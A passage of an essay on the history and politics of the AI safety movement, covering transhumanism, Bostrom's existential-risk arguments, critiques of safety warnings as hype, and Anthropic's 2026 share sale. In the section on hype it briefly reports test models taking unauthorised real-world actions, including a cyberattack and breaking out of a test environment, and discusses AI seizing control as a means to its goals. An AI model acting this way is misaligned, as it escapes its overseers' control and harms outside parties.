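Bostrom reached a similar worry by an academic route. He joined the Extropian list in 1996 as a graduate student in London, and a year or two later founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce. The association was for people who shared the Extropians' hopes but not necessarily their politics. Its founding declaration, which More helped to write, endorsed no party or programme. It said that unnecessary bans on technology would be tragic, but so would a disaster or war that drove intelligent life to extinction.

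In March 2002 the association's journal published Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks", which defined the term much as longtermists do now. He listed nuclear war, the misuse of nanotechnology and a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of such a catastrophe. In one of his examples, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person in the process.

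Three parts of Bostrom's argument contradict Extropian doctrine. More relied on experiment and the correction of errors, but Bostrom pointed out that no one can learn from an error that kills everyone. More trusted the market, but Bostrom thought it would supply too little protection, because there is little profit today in protecting people who do not exist yet. More also wanted to dissolve states, while Bostrom wanted them to cooperate and, if necessary, override the sovereignty of a country that endangered the whole species. Bell and Taillandier regard this faith in coordination between states as a departure from most earlier transhumanists.

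Hughes finished the second version of his paper that same month. In its abstract, he wrote that transhumanists needed to distance themselves from their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept a role for government in making the new technologies fair and safe. He hoped this would attract a larger audience. Read alone, the passage sounds like public relations advice, and some critics have treated the whole turn to safety as a strategy.

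Hughes cared about public relations, but he had other reasons too. In a 2001 message to the list titled *Why democratic transhumanism*, he said that regulation would reassure the public, but he also argued that "Anarcho-capitalism is bad social science." He said that markets needed laws and courts, and compared Russia in the 1990s, which had a market without a working state, with Germany and Sweden. He said very little about machines that might kill everyone. When he wrote about safety, he mostly meant the kind of regulation that covers medicines, so his paper is poor evidence of why Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to fear AI.

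More had begun to soften his principles some years before this. In 1996 he told the list that "Self-Ownership" would replace "Spontaneous Order", but the third version of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) called the replacement "Open Society" instead. It allowed for hierarchical and bureaucratic institutions as long as people were free to leave them, and More wrote that Extropians were not attached to any particular economic structure. The 2002 poll showed that most of his readers were still libertarians, but the official principles had moved away from the pure market before anyone turned them into a programme for AI safety.

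### Older than California

Hughes's talk of "roots" annoyed some people on the list. One member objected in a reply that transhumanism could just as well have "technocrat communist roots", and Bell and Taillandier's history suggests he had a point.

These ideas began in Britain after the First World War with two socialists, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Haldane predicted in 1924 that scientists would grow embryos outside the womb. Bernal, a Marxist, went further in 1929, imagining that people would spend their first 60 to 120 years in a "larval" state, occupied with dancing, poetry and love, after which surgeons would give them new senses and mechanical bodies. He expected their descendants to settle the solar system, but thought capitalism would have to end first.

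Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a liberal who put his hopes in scientific education and international bodies. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, expected computer networks to make governments obsolete. Max More admired Esfandiary and took the idea further. In this account, the movement's centre shifted over the century from Britain to the United States and from socialism to several kinds of liberalism, while computing joined biology as a way to transform humans.

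If Bell and Taillandier are right, the hope for a posthuman future is about sixty years older than the Extropians and did not originally depend on free markets. The Extropians added the reliance on markets, along with much of the Californian style. When Bostrom turned to international institutions, he dropped that recent reliance on markets and in that respect moved closer to Huxley. A critic can still say that Bostrom and Yudkowsky came to transhumanism through a Californian mailing list, but that does not make everything they believed Californian.

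Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* also divides transhumanist visions of the posthuman future by their politics, into libertarian, liberal and conservative. Libertarians envision revolutionary change. Liberals expect gradual progress through the ethical use of technologies that enhance people. Conservatives focus on reducing existential risk, so that intelligence and civilisation last. "Conservative" here means wanting above all to avoid losing what already exists, and has nothing to do with Gingrich.

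Bell and Taillandier treat Bostrom as a liberal, because he wants states and markets under some form of global oversight, but they find conservative implications in his work on existential risk. Haldane and Bernal wanted to abolish capitalism and the Extropians wanted to abolish the state, whereas Bostrom would keep both while superintelligence arrives and share out the benefits afterwards.

The two classifications are compatible because Bostrom wants to conserve present institutions for now, as he thinks a stable world is more likely to reach a transformed one. But the description fits Bostrom better than the movement as a whole. A campaigner for a worldwide ban on superhuman AI may care a great deal about preserving civilisation, yet she is asking governments to do something they have never done.

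### Inheritance and break

Gleiberman makes the fullest case for continuity. She believes the turn to safety was a strategy, and argues that longtermists have replaced the old optimism with sober talk of safety but kept the Extropians' agenda, including space colonies, digital minds, superintelligence, prediction markets, cryptocurrency and self-governing cities. As evidence, she compares the Extropians' early goals with the projects that Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund was promoting in 2022.

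The resemblance between the Extropians and the AI safety movement is no coincidence, because some of the same people were involved in both. Robin Hanson, an early champion of prediction markets, wrote for the Extropians and later ran the blog on which Yudkowsky published the essays that led to LessWrong. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and shared an office with the philosophers who started effective altruism. But the two movements can favor opposite policies even where their interests overlap. The Extropians wanted superintelligence soon and without regulation, while much of the safety movement wants the law to delay or forbid it.

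The evidence about funders is mixed. Peter Thiel, a libertarian investor interested in living much longer, supported Yudkowsky's institute. Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has since been a major funder. Bell and Taillandier put total investment in AI safety since 2015 at more than $300 million, and link it to philosophers and investors who drew on Bostrom's work. People who made fortunes in technology have funded the work throughout. This supports the claim that they have influence over the movement, but it does not show that they or the recipients share More's beliefs.

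The strongest link between the Extropians and AI safety is the hope for a posthuman future. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with R. U. Sirius, Torres says that existential risk originally meant anything that might stop people from creating a posthuman civilisation. This is half right. Bostrom's 2002 paper counts it as a catastrophe if humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, which may seem strange to readers who don't want to become posthuman. But his definition also covers the death of everyone, which they have every reason to care about. Yudkowsky also still hopes for a posthuman future. He wants scientists to make people more intelligent, partly so that someone might eventually be able to build a safe AI.

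The best evidence of a break comes from the sociologist Steve Fuller, a transhumanist who disliked it. In a 2015 article for IEET, a think tank that Bostrom and Hughes had co-founded, he complained that Bostrom's idea of existential risk was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". He thought Bostrom was "precautionary rather than proactionary" and treated risk as a threat when he should have seen an opportunity. Max More had coined "proactionary" for the principle that people should be free to innovate unless the harm is clear.

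Fuller preferred the example of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who imagined what good might come of a nuclear war. Kahn thought people might become more tolerant of human variety, for instance, after radiation caused mutations. Fuller also asked where the cyborgs were in Bostrom's story, since people might merge with the machines before the machines could replace them.

This is a weak argument against Bostrom, because Kahn's scenarios all have survivors who can profit from the disaster, whereas Bostrom was writing about cases with none. It is more valuable as evidence of what had changed, since Fuller had no wish to make the safety movement look respectable and thought Bostrom had abandoned something essential. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, a hostile study written from outside transhumanism, offers a similar test when he writes that anyone who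 found the dangers of enhancement greater than the benefits would seem to contravene the ideology. He also notes that Bostrom and Hughes have both grown uneasy about calling themselves transhumanists. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* likewise treats Bostrom as contradicting More's core tenets, though it still counts him as a transhumanist.

The break has since extended to government institutions. In 2023 the British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to examine the most powerful models, and it later became a permanent institute. Max More wrote in 1996 that he had "no use" for central control by "self-proclaimed experts", and that he would resist anyone who used the state to impose judgements about safety. A government laboratory that tests AI systems is at least a step towards what he opposed, and people who learned to worry about AI from Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among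 those who asked for it.

Many of the movement's recruits have no Extropian past. Holden Karnofsky left a hedge fund to evaluate charities, and in 2012 he published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute and advised donors not to support it. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the danger from AI and was directing Open Philanthropy's money towards reducing it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose career-long research on neural networks made today's systems possible, had thought that machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away or more. He revised that estimate after seeing what language models could do, and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk. Gleiberman's family tree explains where Karnofsky first met the idea, but not why he rejected it and later accepted it, and it explains even less about Hinton's change of mind.

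## Whether warning about AI is a way of promoting it

The Californian Ideology promised freedom through technology, so anyone who traces AI futurism to it has to explain why some AI futurists predict extinction. Critics usually answer that predicting extinction is a way of promoting AI. Saying that a machine could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and the people who say so often have a safer version to offer. Gleiberman makes this argument most fully in her 2023 paper, where she calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism.

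### Gleiberman's argument

Her argument starts in the late 1990s, when the Extropians' optimism and contempt for government had become a liability for other transhumanists, who wanted academics and policymakers to take them seriously. According to Gleiberman, these transhumanists kept much the same programme but began to present it as humanitarian work, which she calls "transhumanitarianism". Some promised to save lives. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, argued that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young, and that curing ageing would add more healthy years than feeding the starving. Others promised to prevent catastrophes, which Gleiberman thinks worked better because talking about safety, unlike talking about curing death, doesn't make someone sound like a techno-optimist.

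She then has to explain why warning about AI would help promote it. She borrows the term "inoculation" from the communication scholar Vincent Mosco for the tactic of admitting a project's flaws in advance so that later attacks do less damage. She also cites the French critic Roland Barthes, who in 1957 called such admissions "a paradoxical but incontrovertible means of exalting" an idea. An advertiser who concedes that margarine isn't butter has dealt with the customer's main objection and can move on to the price. Similarly, someone who opens with the dangers of AI is hard to accuse of naive optimism, and governments have a reason to ask for their advice.

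The last premise is that the movement never gave up the aim of building the technology. Bostrom told a journalist in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping everyone out. Gleiberman concludes that the movement offers the public a choice between good AI and bad AI, but not the option of having none.

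Gleiberman cites Open Philanthropy's grants as evidence of where this leads. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT and set off a race to build larger models. Its AI safety grants also supported the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who co-founded a company that makes robots to pick goods in warehouses. Gleiberman says that such work protects employers from "unruly human workers" rather than humanity from AI, which is close to what Barbrook and Cameron meant by the golem. The OpenAI grant is the better example, because robotics researchers often start companies, whoever funded their research.

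The quotations from Bostrom and Soares are evidence that some leading figures kept the old hope. They are weaker evidence of what the two men want done now, because a person can think it would be very sad never to build advanced AI and still want to wait until it is safer to do so.

The comparison with a vaccine also has a weakness. A vaccine is safe because the germ in it is dead or weakened, and the faults that advertisers admit to are usually small, whereas AI companies have warned that their product may kill everyone. Gleiberman could reply that this warning was also safe to make, because it concerned a hypothetical future, had no consequences for anyone and drew attention away from known problems such as biased algorithms. That reply was reasonable in April 2023, but it is less convincing now that employees of AI companies talk about extinction within a decade and senators talk about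 pausing the industry.

### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

Gleiberman relies heavily on *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper on what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. Bostrom starts from an estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He thinks each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second with technology that engineers have at least sketched on paper. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 10²⁵ simulated people per star, or 10³⁸ for the whole supercluster.

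If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so about 3 × 10²⁸ lives are lost per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, he repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and gets a loss of over ten trillion lives per second.

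Bostrom acknowledges that this seems to be an argument for building everything as fast as possible, but he argues for the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do today is likely to delay the settlement of space by more than a few decades. Suppose a settled universe would last a billion years and produce good lives at a steady rate. A delay of ten million years would lose one per cent of those lives. Raising the chance of settling the universe at all by one percentage point would gain at least as many on average. Bostrom therefore holds that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He writes that reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness.

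On the same assumptions, a ten-year pause in AI development would mean losing one hundred-millionth of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than one chance in a hundred million.

The paper supports the critics in one important respect. Bostrom values safety because it makes expansion more likely. By his reasoning, if humanity lived in peace on one planet for a million years and then died out, almost all potential value would be lost. A permanent ban on AI would likewise be nearly as bad as extinction if nobody could settle space without AI. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, complains that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a fair and sustainable society that makes no major technological progress.

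But Gleiberman also says that effective altruists want safe AI "as quickly as possible", with some allowance for balancing speed against safety. In Bostrom's calculations, speed counts for almost nothing against safety, and he writes that when the two conflict, the total utilitarian should always choose safety. Later writers seem to have accepted this. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the effective altruists' own reference guide, authors who use the phrase typically mean the loss when expansion fails or goes wrong, and seldom the loss from delay.

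The case for speed comes from a more ordinary ethics, which Bostrom considers near the end of the paper. It counts only people who are alive now or will be in any case, and sees no loss if other possible people never exist. If nobody alive today could live to see space settled, extinction would deprive each of them of about forty years of life. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty, but it would not outweigh every other concern. If technology might instead keep some of them alive for billions of years, they have a reason to hurry, because they will die of old age if it arrives too late. They have to weigh that risk against the risk of a catastrophe. The young Yudkowsky, impatient about 150,000 deaths a day, was thinking along these lines. Concern for trillions of unborn people, which critics find so sinister, makes speed less urgent.

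None of this shows that a pause would make anyone safer. If a pause only let a more careless developer catch up, Bostrom's arithmetic would count just as strongly against it. A campaigner for a halt and a company racing to build advanced AI first can therefore both cite Bostrom's paper in support, and they disagree about how rivals will behave.

### Hype that runs on fear

In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and helps to spread it. For example, a critic who warns that social media companies can control people's minds is repeating what those companies tell their advertisers and adding only that it is bad. Vinsel's main complaint was that such critics, who could be sincere, had mistaken a sales pitch for an accurate description.

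In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Belsunces Gonçalves applies a similar idea to AGI. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints its buyers. He argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype", which can last much longer because nobody agrees on what AGI is, when it will arrive or what it will be for, so no disappointment is final. Fear sustains it as well as hope does. Threats attract attention, make the executives who talk about them look like responsible guardians, and can create new markets. His best example is Worldcoin, a Sam Altman venture that offers a system of digital identity for a world full of AI, and so sells a remedy for a problem that Altman's other company is helping to create.

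Belsunces Gonçalves compares this with the way the tobacco industry used uncertainty. But cigarette companies spread doubt to deny that their product was dangerous, while AI companies have told the public that theirs might be. The difference may be that being deadly doesn't make a cigarette more useful, whereas an AI capable of defeating humanity could presumably also do valuable work for a company. Even so, AI companies' opponents can cite their admission of danger, which is the kind of admission tobacco companies spent decades trying to avoid.

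Both "hype" and "criti-hype" imply exaggeration, so the charge fails if AI systems can do what people fear. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI remained almost entirely speculative. A year later, some of the warnings had become easier to check. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

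These incidents also bear on Grba's objection that there is no reason to believe software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose unless a human told it to. Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that a machine would take control as a means to whatever goal it already had. A model that breaks out of a test environment while working on an assigned task is a small example of this. Such an incident is far less serious than extinction, but it is more concrete than a promise about an undefined future.

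Another problem with the theory of deep hype is that almost anything seems to confirm it. Belsunces Gonçalves counts as part of the hype Andreessen's manifesto against slowing AI down, the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training large models, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* demanding that everyone shut the work down. (He dates the letter to six days after Altman's Senate testimony that May, but it came out nearly two months before the testimony.) If a call to build faster and a call to stop both add to the hype, it is hard to see what anyone could say about AI that would not.

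The theory is worth testing only if it rules something out. It might predict that investment in AI companies rises more after a prominent warning than it would have without one. Neither Gleiberman nor Belsunces Gonçalves makes that comparison. It might also predict that executives are calmer in private than in public. Internal documents could show whether they are, just as such documents revealed what tobacco executives said in private. If the warnings are a sales technique, the people who give them should also rarely lose money by doing so or support measures that would cost the companies a lot.

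### Before there was anything to sell

The fear of intelligent machines is much older than the companies that build them. Grba traces the idea of a machine that improves itself beyond human control to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the mid-1940s, and to the codebreaker Jack Good, who developed it two decades later. Norbert Wiener's warning came between them, in 1960. Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" seven years before DeepMind was founded, when nobody could invest in superintelligence.

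So the fear did not begin as advertising for a product. Gleiberman makes a slightly different claim, that transhumanists wanted money for research, and a research programme needs donors long before it has customers. But the order of events also fits this claim poorly. The Singularity Institute made its most extravagant appeals to donors in 2002, while it still meant to build a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's growing fear later turned it against that project, which would be surprising if he had adopted the fear as a way of getting AI built.

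Fear was also common among researchers with no particular connection to Yudkowsky. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question specified losing control of advanced systems as the cause. They had an interest in their field seeming important, but few of them were selling safety.

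Anthropic fits the critics' account much better. It sells AI, and it has made its concern about AI part of its public identity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, primarily because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early staff came from the safety movement.

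The founders were therefore worried about AI before they had anything to sell, but their worry also helped them hire. Some people who might have found an ordinary software company dull, or an ordinary AI company reckless, joined a leading AI developer because they thought AI was dangerous. Some effective altruists have complained about this too, arguing that even a careful competitor pushes the others to move faster.

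### A resignation and a share sale

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt," so he had evidently heard the theory that such warnings are promotion. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) mentions sceptics who see the companies' talk of danger as a way of making their products seem all-powerful.

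His finances mostly support his account. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic stock vested, so he could gain nothing from a higher valuation there. He still owned OpenAI shares, which would rise in value if his warning impressed investors and fall if it led to the slowdown he later campaigned for. A person can also give up money for attention, and Coxon got over 100 million views in a few days. Still, he made a financial sacrifice that a company's marketing department would not make.

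The colleagues who stayed are a harder case, since they are still paid to build what they fear. Two of them supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that the more senior employees were more concerned. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and telling investors that it had no such plan was an odd way to promote a company known for safety.

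Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded more smoothly. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. This is an especially clear example of inoculation in Gleiberman's sense, because Amodei accepted most of an accusation of recklessness and the company carried on.

The inoculation did not protect the industry from politicians. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Sanders based his case on the companies' own admissions that the technology could threaten humanity's future, which he could not have done if the industry had kept quiet.

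Coxon was not responsible for all of this. Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had since turned against data centres, largely over their effect on electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That was months before Coxon's post, so it is weak evidence about the effect of predicting extinction. The size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he was right, either. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how a belief, true or false, can spread simply because people keep hearing it.

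Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its initial share sale, but investors were not scared off. On November 19 the company raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Perhaps the warning helped convince buyers that the product was powerful, or perhaps they didn't read it. A prospectus is a poor place to look for marketing anyway, because companies list every risk they can think of there so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding one.

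### The safety movement against Anthropic

The day before the sale, quite a few of Anthropic's former allies accused it of promoting itself with both warnings about AI and claims of safety. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which they signed, says that the company warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Hiscott and Hendrycks write that the Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, led the effort. The center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that the center joined a coalition.

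Critics of AI futurism have made much the same charge for years, but here people in the safety movement were making it. Soares signed, as did the leaders of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. So did Torres, under the description "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". Guillaume Verdon, the accelerationist better known as Beff Jezos, also signed, though he presumably dislikes Anthropic for different reasons than Soares does. We therefore can't infer from a signature what someone believes about extinction. But some of the people who fear AI most were willing to attack the company that has done most to publicize that fear, at the moment when the attack could harm it most.

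One can also think that the warnings are marketing without thinking that the danger is real. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She and Soares agree about the branding, though they disagree about nearly everything else. She thinks the company has worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about the everyday errors of chatbots.

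An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. Anthropic is thus open about wanting safety to sell, which isn't dishonest in itself. A car maker can advertise its brakes without lying about accidents. But the car maker benefits when customers think about accidents, and critics are right to keep in mind that Anthropic has a similar interest when it describes the risks of AI.

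The same theory is much harder to apply to the campaigners. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. A determined critic could say that even this made Anthropic look formidable, but by that reasoning any opposition would count as promotion.

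### Sincere warnings and their effects

Much of the argument about promotion runs together why people give a warning, what they hope to achieve by it and what it actually brings about. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is a case where these may have come apart. The foundation was worried about AI, and it meant to make the work safer. If Gleiberman is right, it helped a company that then started a race. (How much it helped is uncertain. The $30 million was 0.3% of the $10 billion that Microsoft committed in 2023, though early money often matters more than its size suggests.)

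Gleiberman allows for this possibility when she writes that such investments seem to accelerate harm "even if inadvertently". But the phrase "Trojan horse" implies intent. To justify it, she needs evidence that the movement's leaders meant their warnings to get the technology built. Her main evidence is Hughes's 2002 advice about public support, which does little to explain why Yudkowsky and Bostrom were afraid.

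The critics' best reply is to drop the accusation of deceit, because a warning can be sincere and still attract money and talent to the thing it warns about. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned that new discoveries about uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs and hinted that Germany was interested. Both men had good reason to be frightened and nothing to sell, yet their letter helped start the American effort that produced the bomb. Gleiberman makes a similar point about the missile gap, which she says drove the arms race and so helped create the threat the weapons were meant to counter.

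This reply explains Anthropic's behavior rather well. Coxon says its staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would be as careful. People who reason this way will take each new reason to fear AI as a further reason to build it themselves.

The idea that warning about a technology promotes it explains less about people who want the technology stopped. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Their warning also implied that the product was more powerful than anyone had thought, but they wanted people to stop making it, and within fifteen years governments had agreed to phase it down. Einstein and Szilard, by contrast, had asked Roosevelt to speed up nuclear research.

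People who hear a warning may not respond as the speaker wants. A general who learns that AI could defeat any army may decide to buy it, even if the person who told him wanted a ban. Szilard learned this in the summer of 1945, when he collected fellow scientists' signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly announced surrender terms. President Truman probably never saw the petition.

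## Whether the safety movement treats advanced AI as inevitable

Szilard collected signatures because he thought people could still decide not to use the bomb. A technological determinist would have seen no point in a petition. Barbrook and Cameron argued that technological determinism united the different ideas in the Californian Ideology. If the AI safety movement shares this determinism, it has inherited the ideology's central belief.

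### Three kinds of determinism

Critics who accuse AI futurists of determinism may have any of three beliefs in mind:

- Flat inevitability: advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does.
- Conditional inevitability: advanced AI will arrive unless the world coordinates to stop it.
- Determinism about effects: what advanced AI does to people will follow from the technology, and not from the institutions that own or govern it.

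Flat inevitability closes the debate about whether to build AI, leaving only questions such as how to tax it or share the gains. Conditional inevitability opens that debate because it makes the outcome depend on a political decision. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist, but she becomes one if she adds that no surgeon will ever be available. Much of the quarrel over AI is about the equivalent claim, that the necessary political decision will never be made.

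If a technology has the same effects whoever controls it, there is no reason to debate who should own AI. In the 2018 Nautilus interview *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*, Nate Soares compared a badly designed AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders the broom to fill a cauldron, and it obeys too well and floods the workshop. The workshop would have flooded whoever owned it. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think much the same about superintelligence, so it matters little to them whether a company, a university or an elected government builds the first one.

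The claim that superintelligence would be lethal in anyone's hands looks like an evasion to a critic who thinks a technology's harm comes from the people who control it. But some harms don't depend on who controls the technology. A tonne of coal warms the planet equally whether a private firm or a nationalised one burns it. And if the claim about superintelligence is true, how to prevent anyone from having it is still a political question.

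Gingrich and *Wired*'s favourite authors came close to saying both that new technology was certain to arrive and that its effects were already determined. On that view, politicians had little to do except get out of the way.

### The evidence that they do

Bostrom has said that superintelligence will happen, barring catastrophe. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) says more generally that people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can give them unless they effectively stop doing research. According to Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom also thought that if humanity "was sane and had our act together globally", it would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build one safely. He therefore treats superintelligence as inevitable only if research continues, and he evidently doubts that humanity will coordinate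 to stop or postpone it. Most of his book is about controlling a superintelligence rather than preventing one.

Bostrom also compares human workers with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors replaced them. The comparison may be a fair guide to what happens to wages, but people, unlike horses, can have a political say in whether a technology is adopted.

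The best evidence that the movement once behaved as if AI were inevitable comes from one of its own members, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, the group that surveyed machine learning researchers about extinction. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that people around her who feared extinction had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI down. In her mocking summary, they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness and given up, but still thought it unrealistic to ask everyone else to stop.

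Grace collected the reasons people in the movement gave for not trying to stop AI development. They argued that China or a careless company would win the race, that regulation would fail because voters like jobs and cures, and that AI researchers were friends of the movement and would feel betrayed. Some also hoped to live long enough to enjoy what a safe AI would bring. Few of these reasons alone amount to a belief that advanced AI is inevitable, but they had the same effect. People who thought a technology might kill everyone went for years without seriously discussing whether to ask its makers to stop. Grace admits that she saw only one part of a large community.

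*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) argues that the heads of AI companies write as if advanced AI were inevitable. It studies two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and says that the path to the next age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett calls this "teleological naturalization", or presenting the decisions of particular firms and investors as the next stage of history. Altman also sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked", leaving out who paid for it and who backed other approaches.

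Amodei believes that ordinary moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI can get humanity there sooner. Barkett criticizes both men for never mentioning other futures, such as slower development or development under different institutions, let alone arguing against them.

The reading is more convincing for Altman than for Amodei, who says that humanity was heading this way "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". But even Altman isn't consistent, because in the same essay he warns that without enough infrastructure, people will fight wars over AI and it will become mostly a tool for the rich. So he thinks its effects depend on what people do, though the warning also serves his interests because he needs money for data centres. Barkett acknowledges having no evidence of how readers interpreted the essays. Altman and Amodei also both run companies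 that sell AI, so the study is a poor guide to what campaigners outside those companies believe.

*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) extends the charge to the campaigners. It claims in one sentence that "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to kill everyone, share the accelerationists' premise that AGI is inevitable and differ only on whether it brings extinction or flourishing. The only support it cites is a *Washington Post* article from May 2023. But by then thousands of people had signed a letter asking AI companies to pause. The claim does fit some of the worried people who work at those companies. Coxon described his colleagues at Anthropic as locked in a race, and someone who believes that will treat AI's arrival as a given.

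### If one firm stops, another will build it

Grace answers that people often hold back valuable technologies without a world government. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, and a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Valuable technologies can also go undeveloped when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

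In most of these cases, the technology was only delayed. Penicillin did arrive, and several states did build nuclear weapons. None of the technologies on her list was expected to do almost everybody's job, so the pressure to build AI may be much stronger. But most campaigners are asking for a delay.

She then analyzes the idea of an arms race by comparing three games in which two players each decide whether to build. In the arms race, a player gives up one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes all ten of the other's units. In a "suicide race", everyone loses ten units if anybody builds. The third game has the same rules as the arms race, except that building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. The table shows one player's expected payoff in each game.

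| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only you build | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these payoffs, the game is an arms race when the chance of doom is below 45%, and each player does best to build whatever the other does. Between 45% and 90% it is a copying game, in which the best choice is to do what the other player does, so two players who trust each other can both stay out. Above 90% it is a suicide race, and each player does best to stay out whatever the other does.

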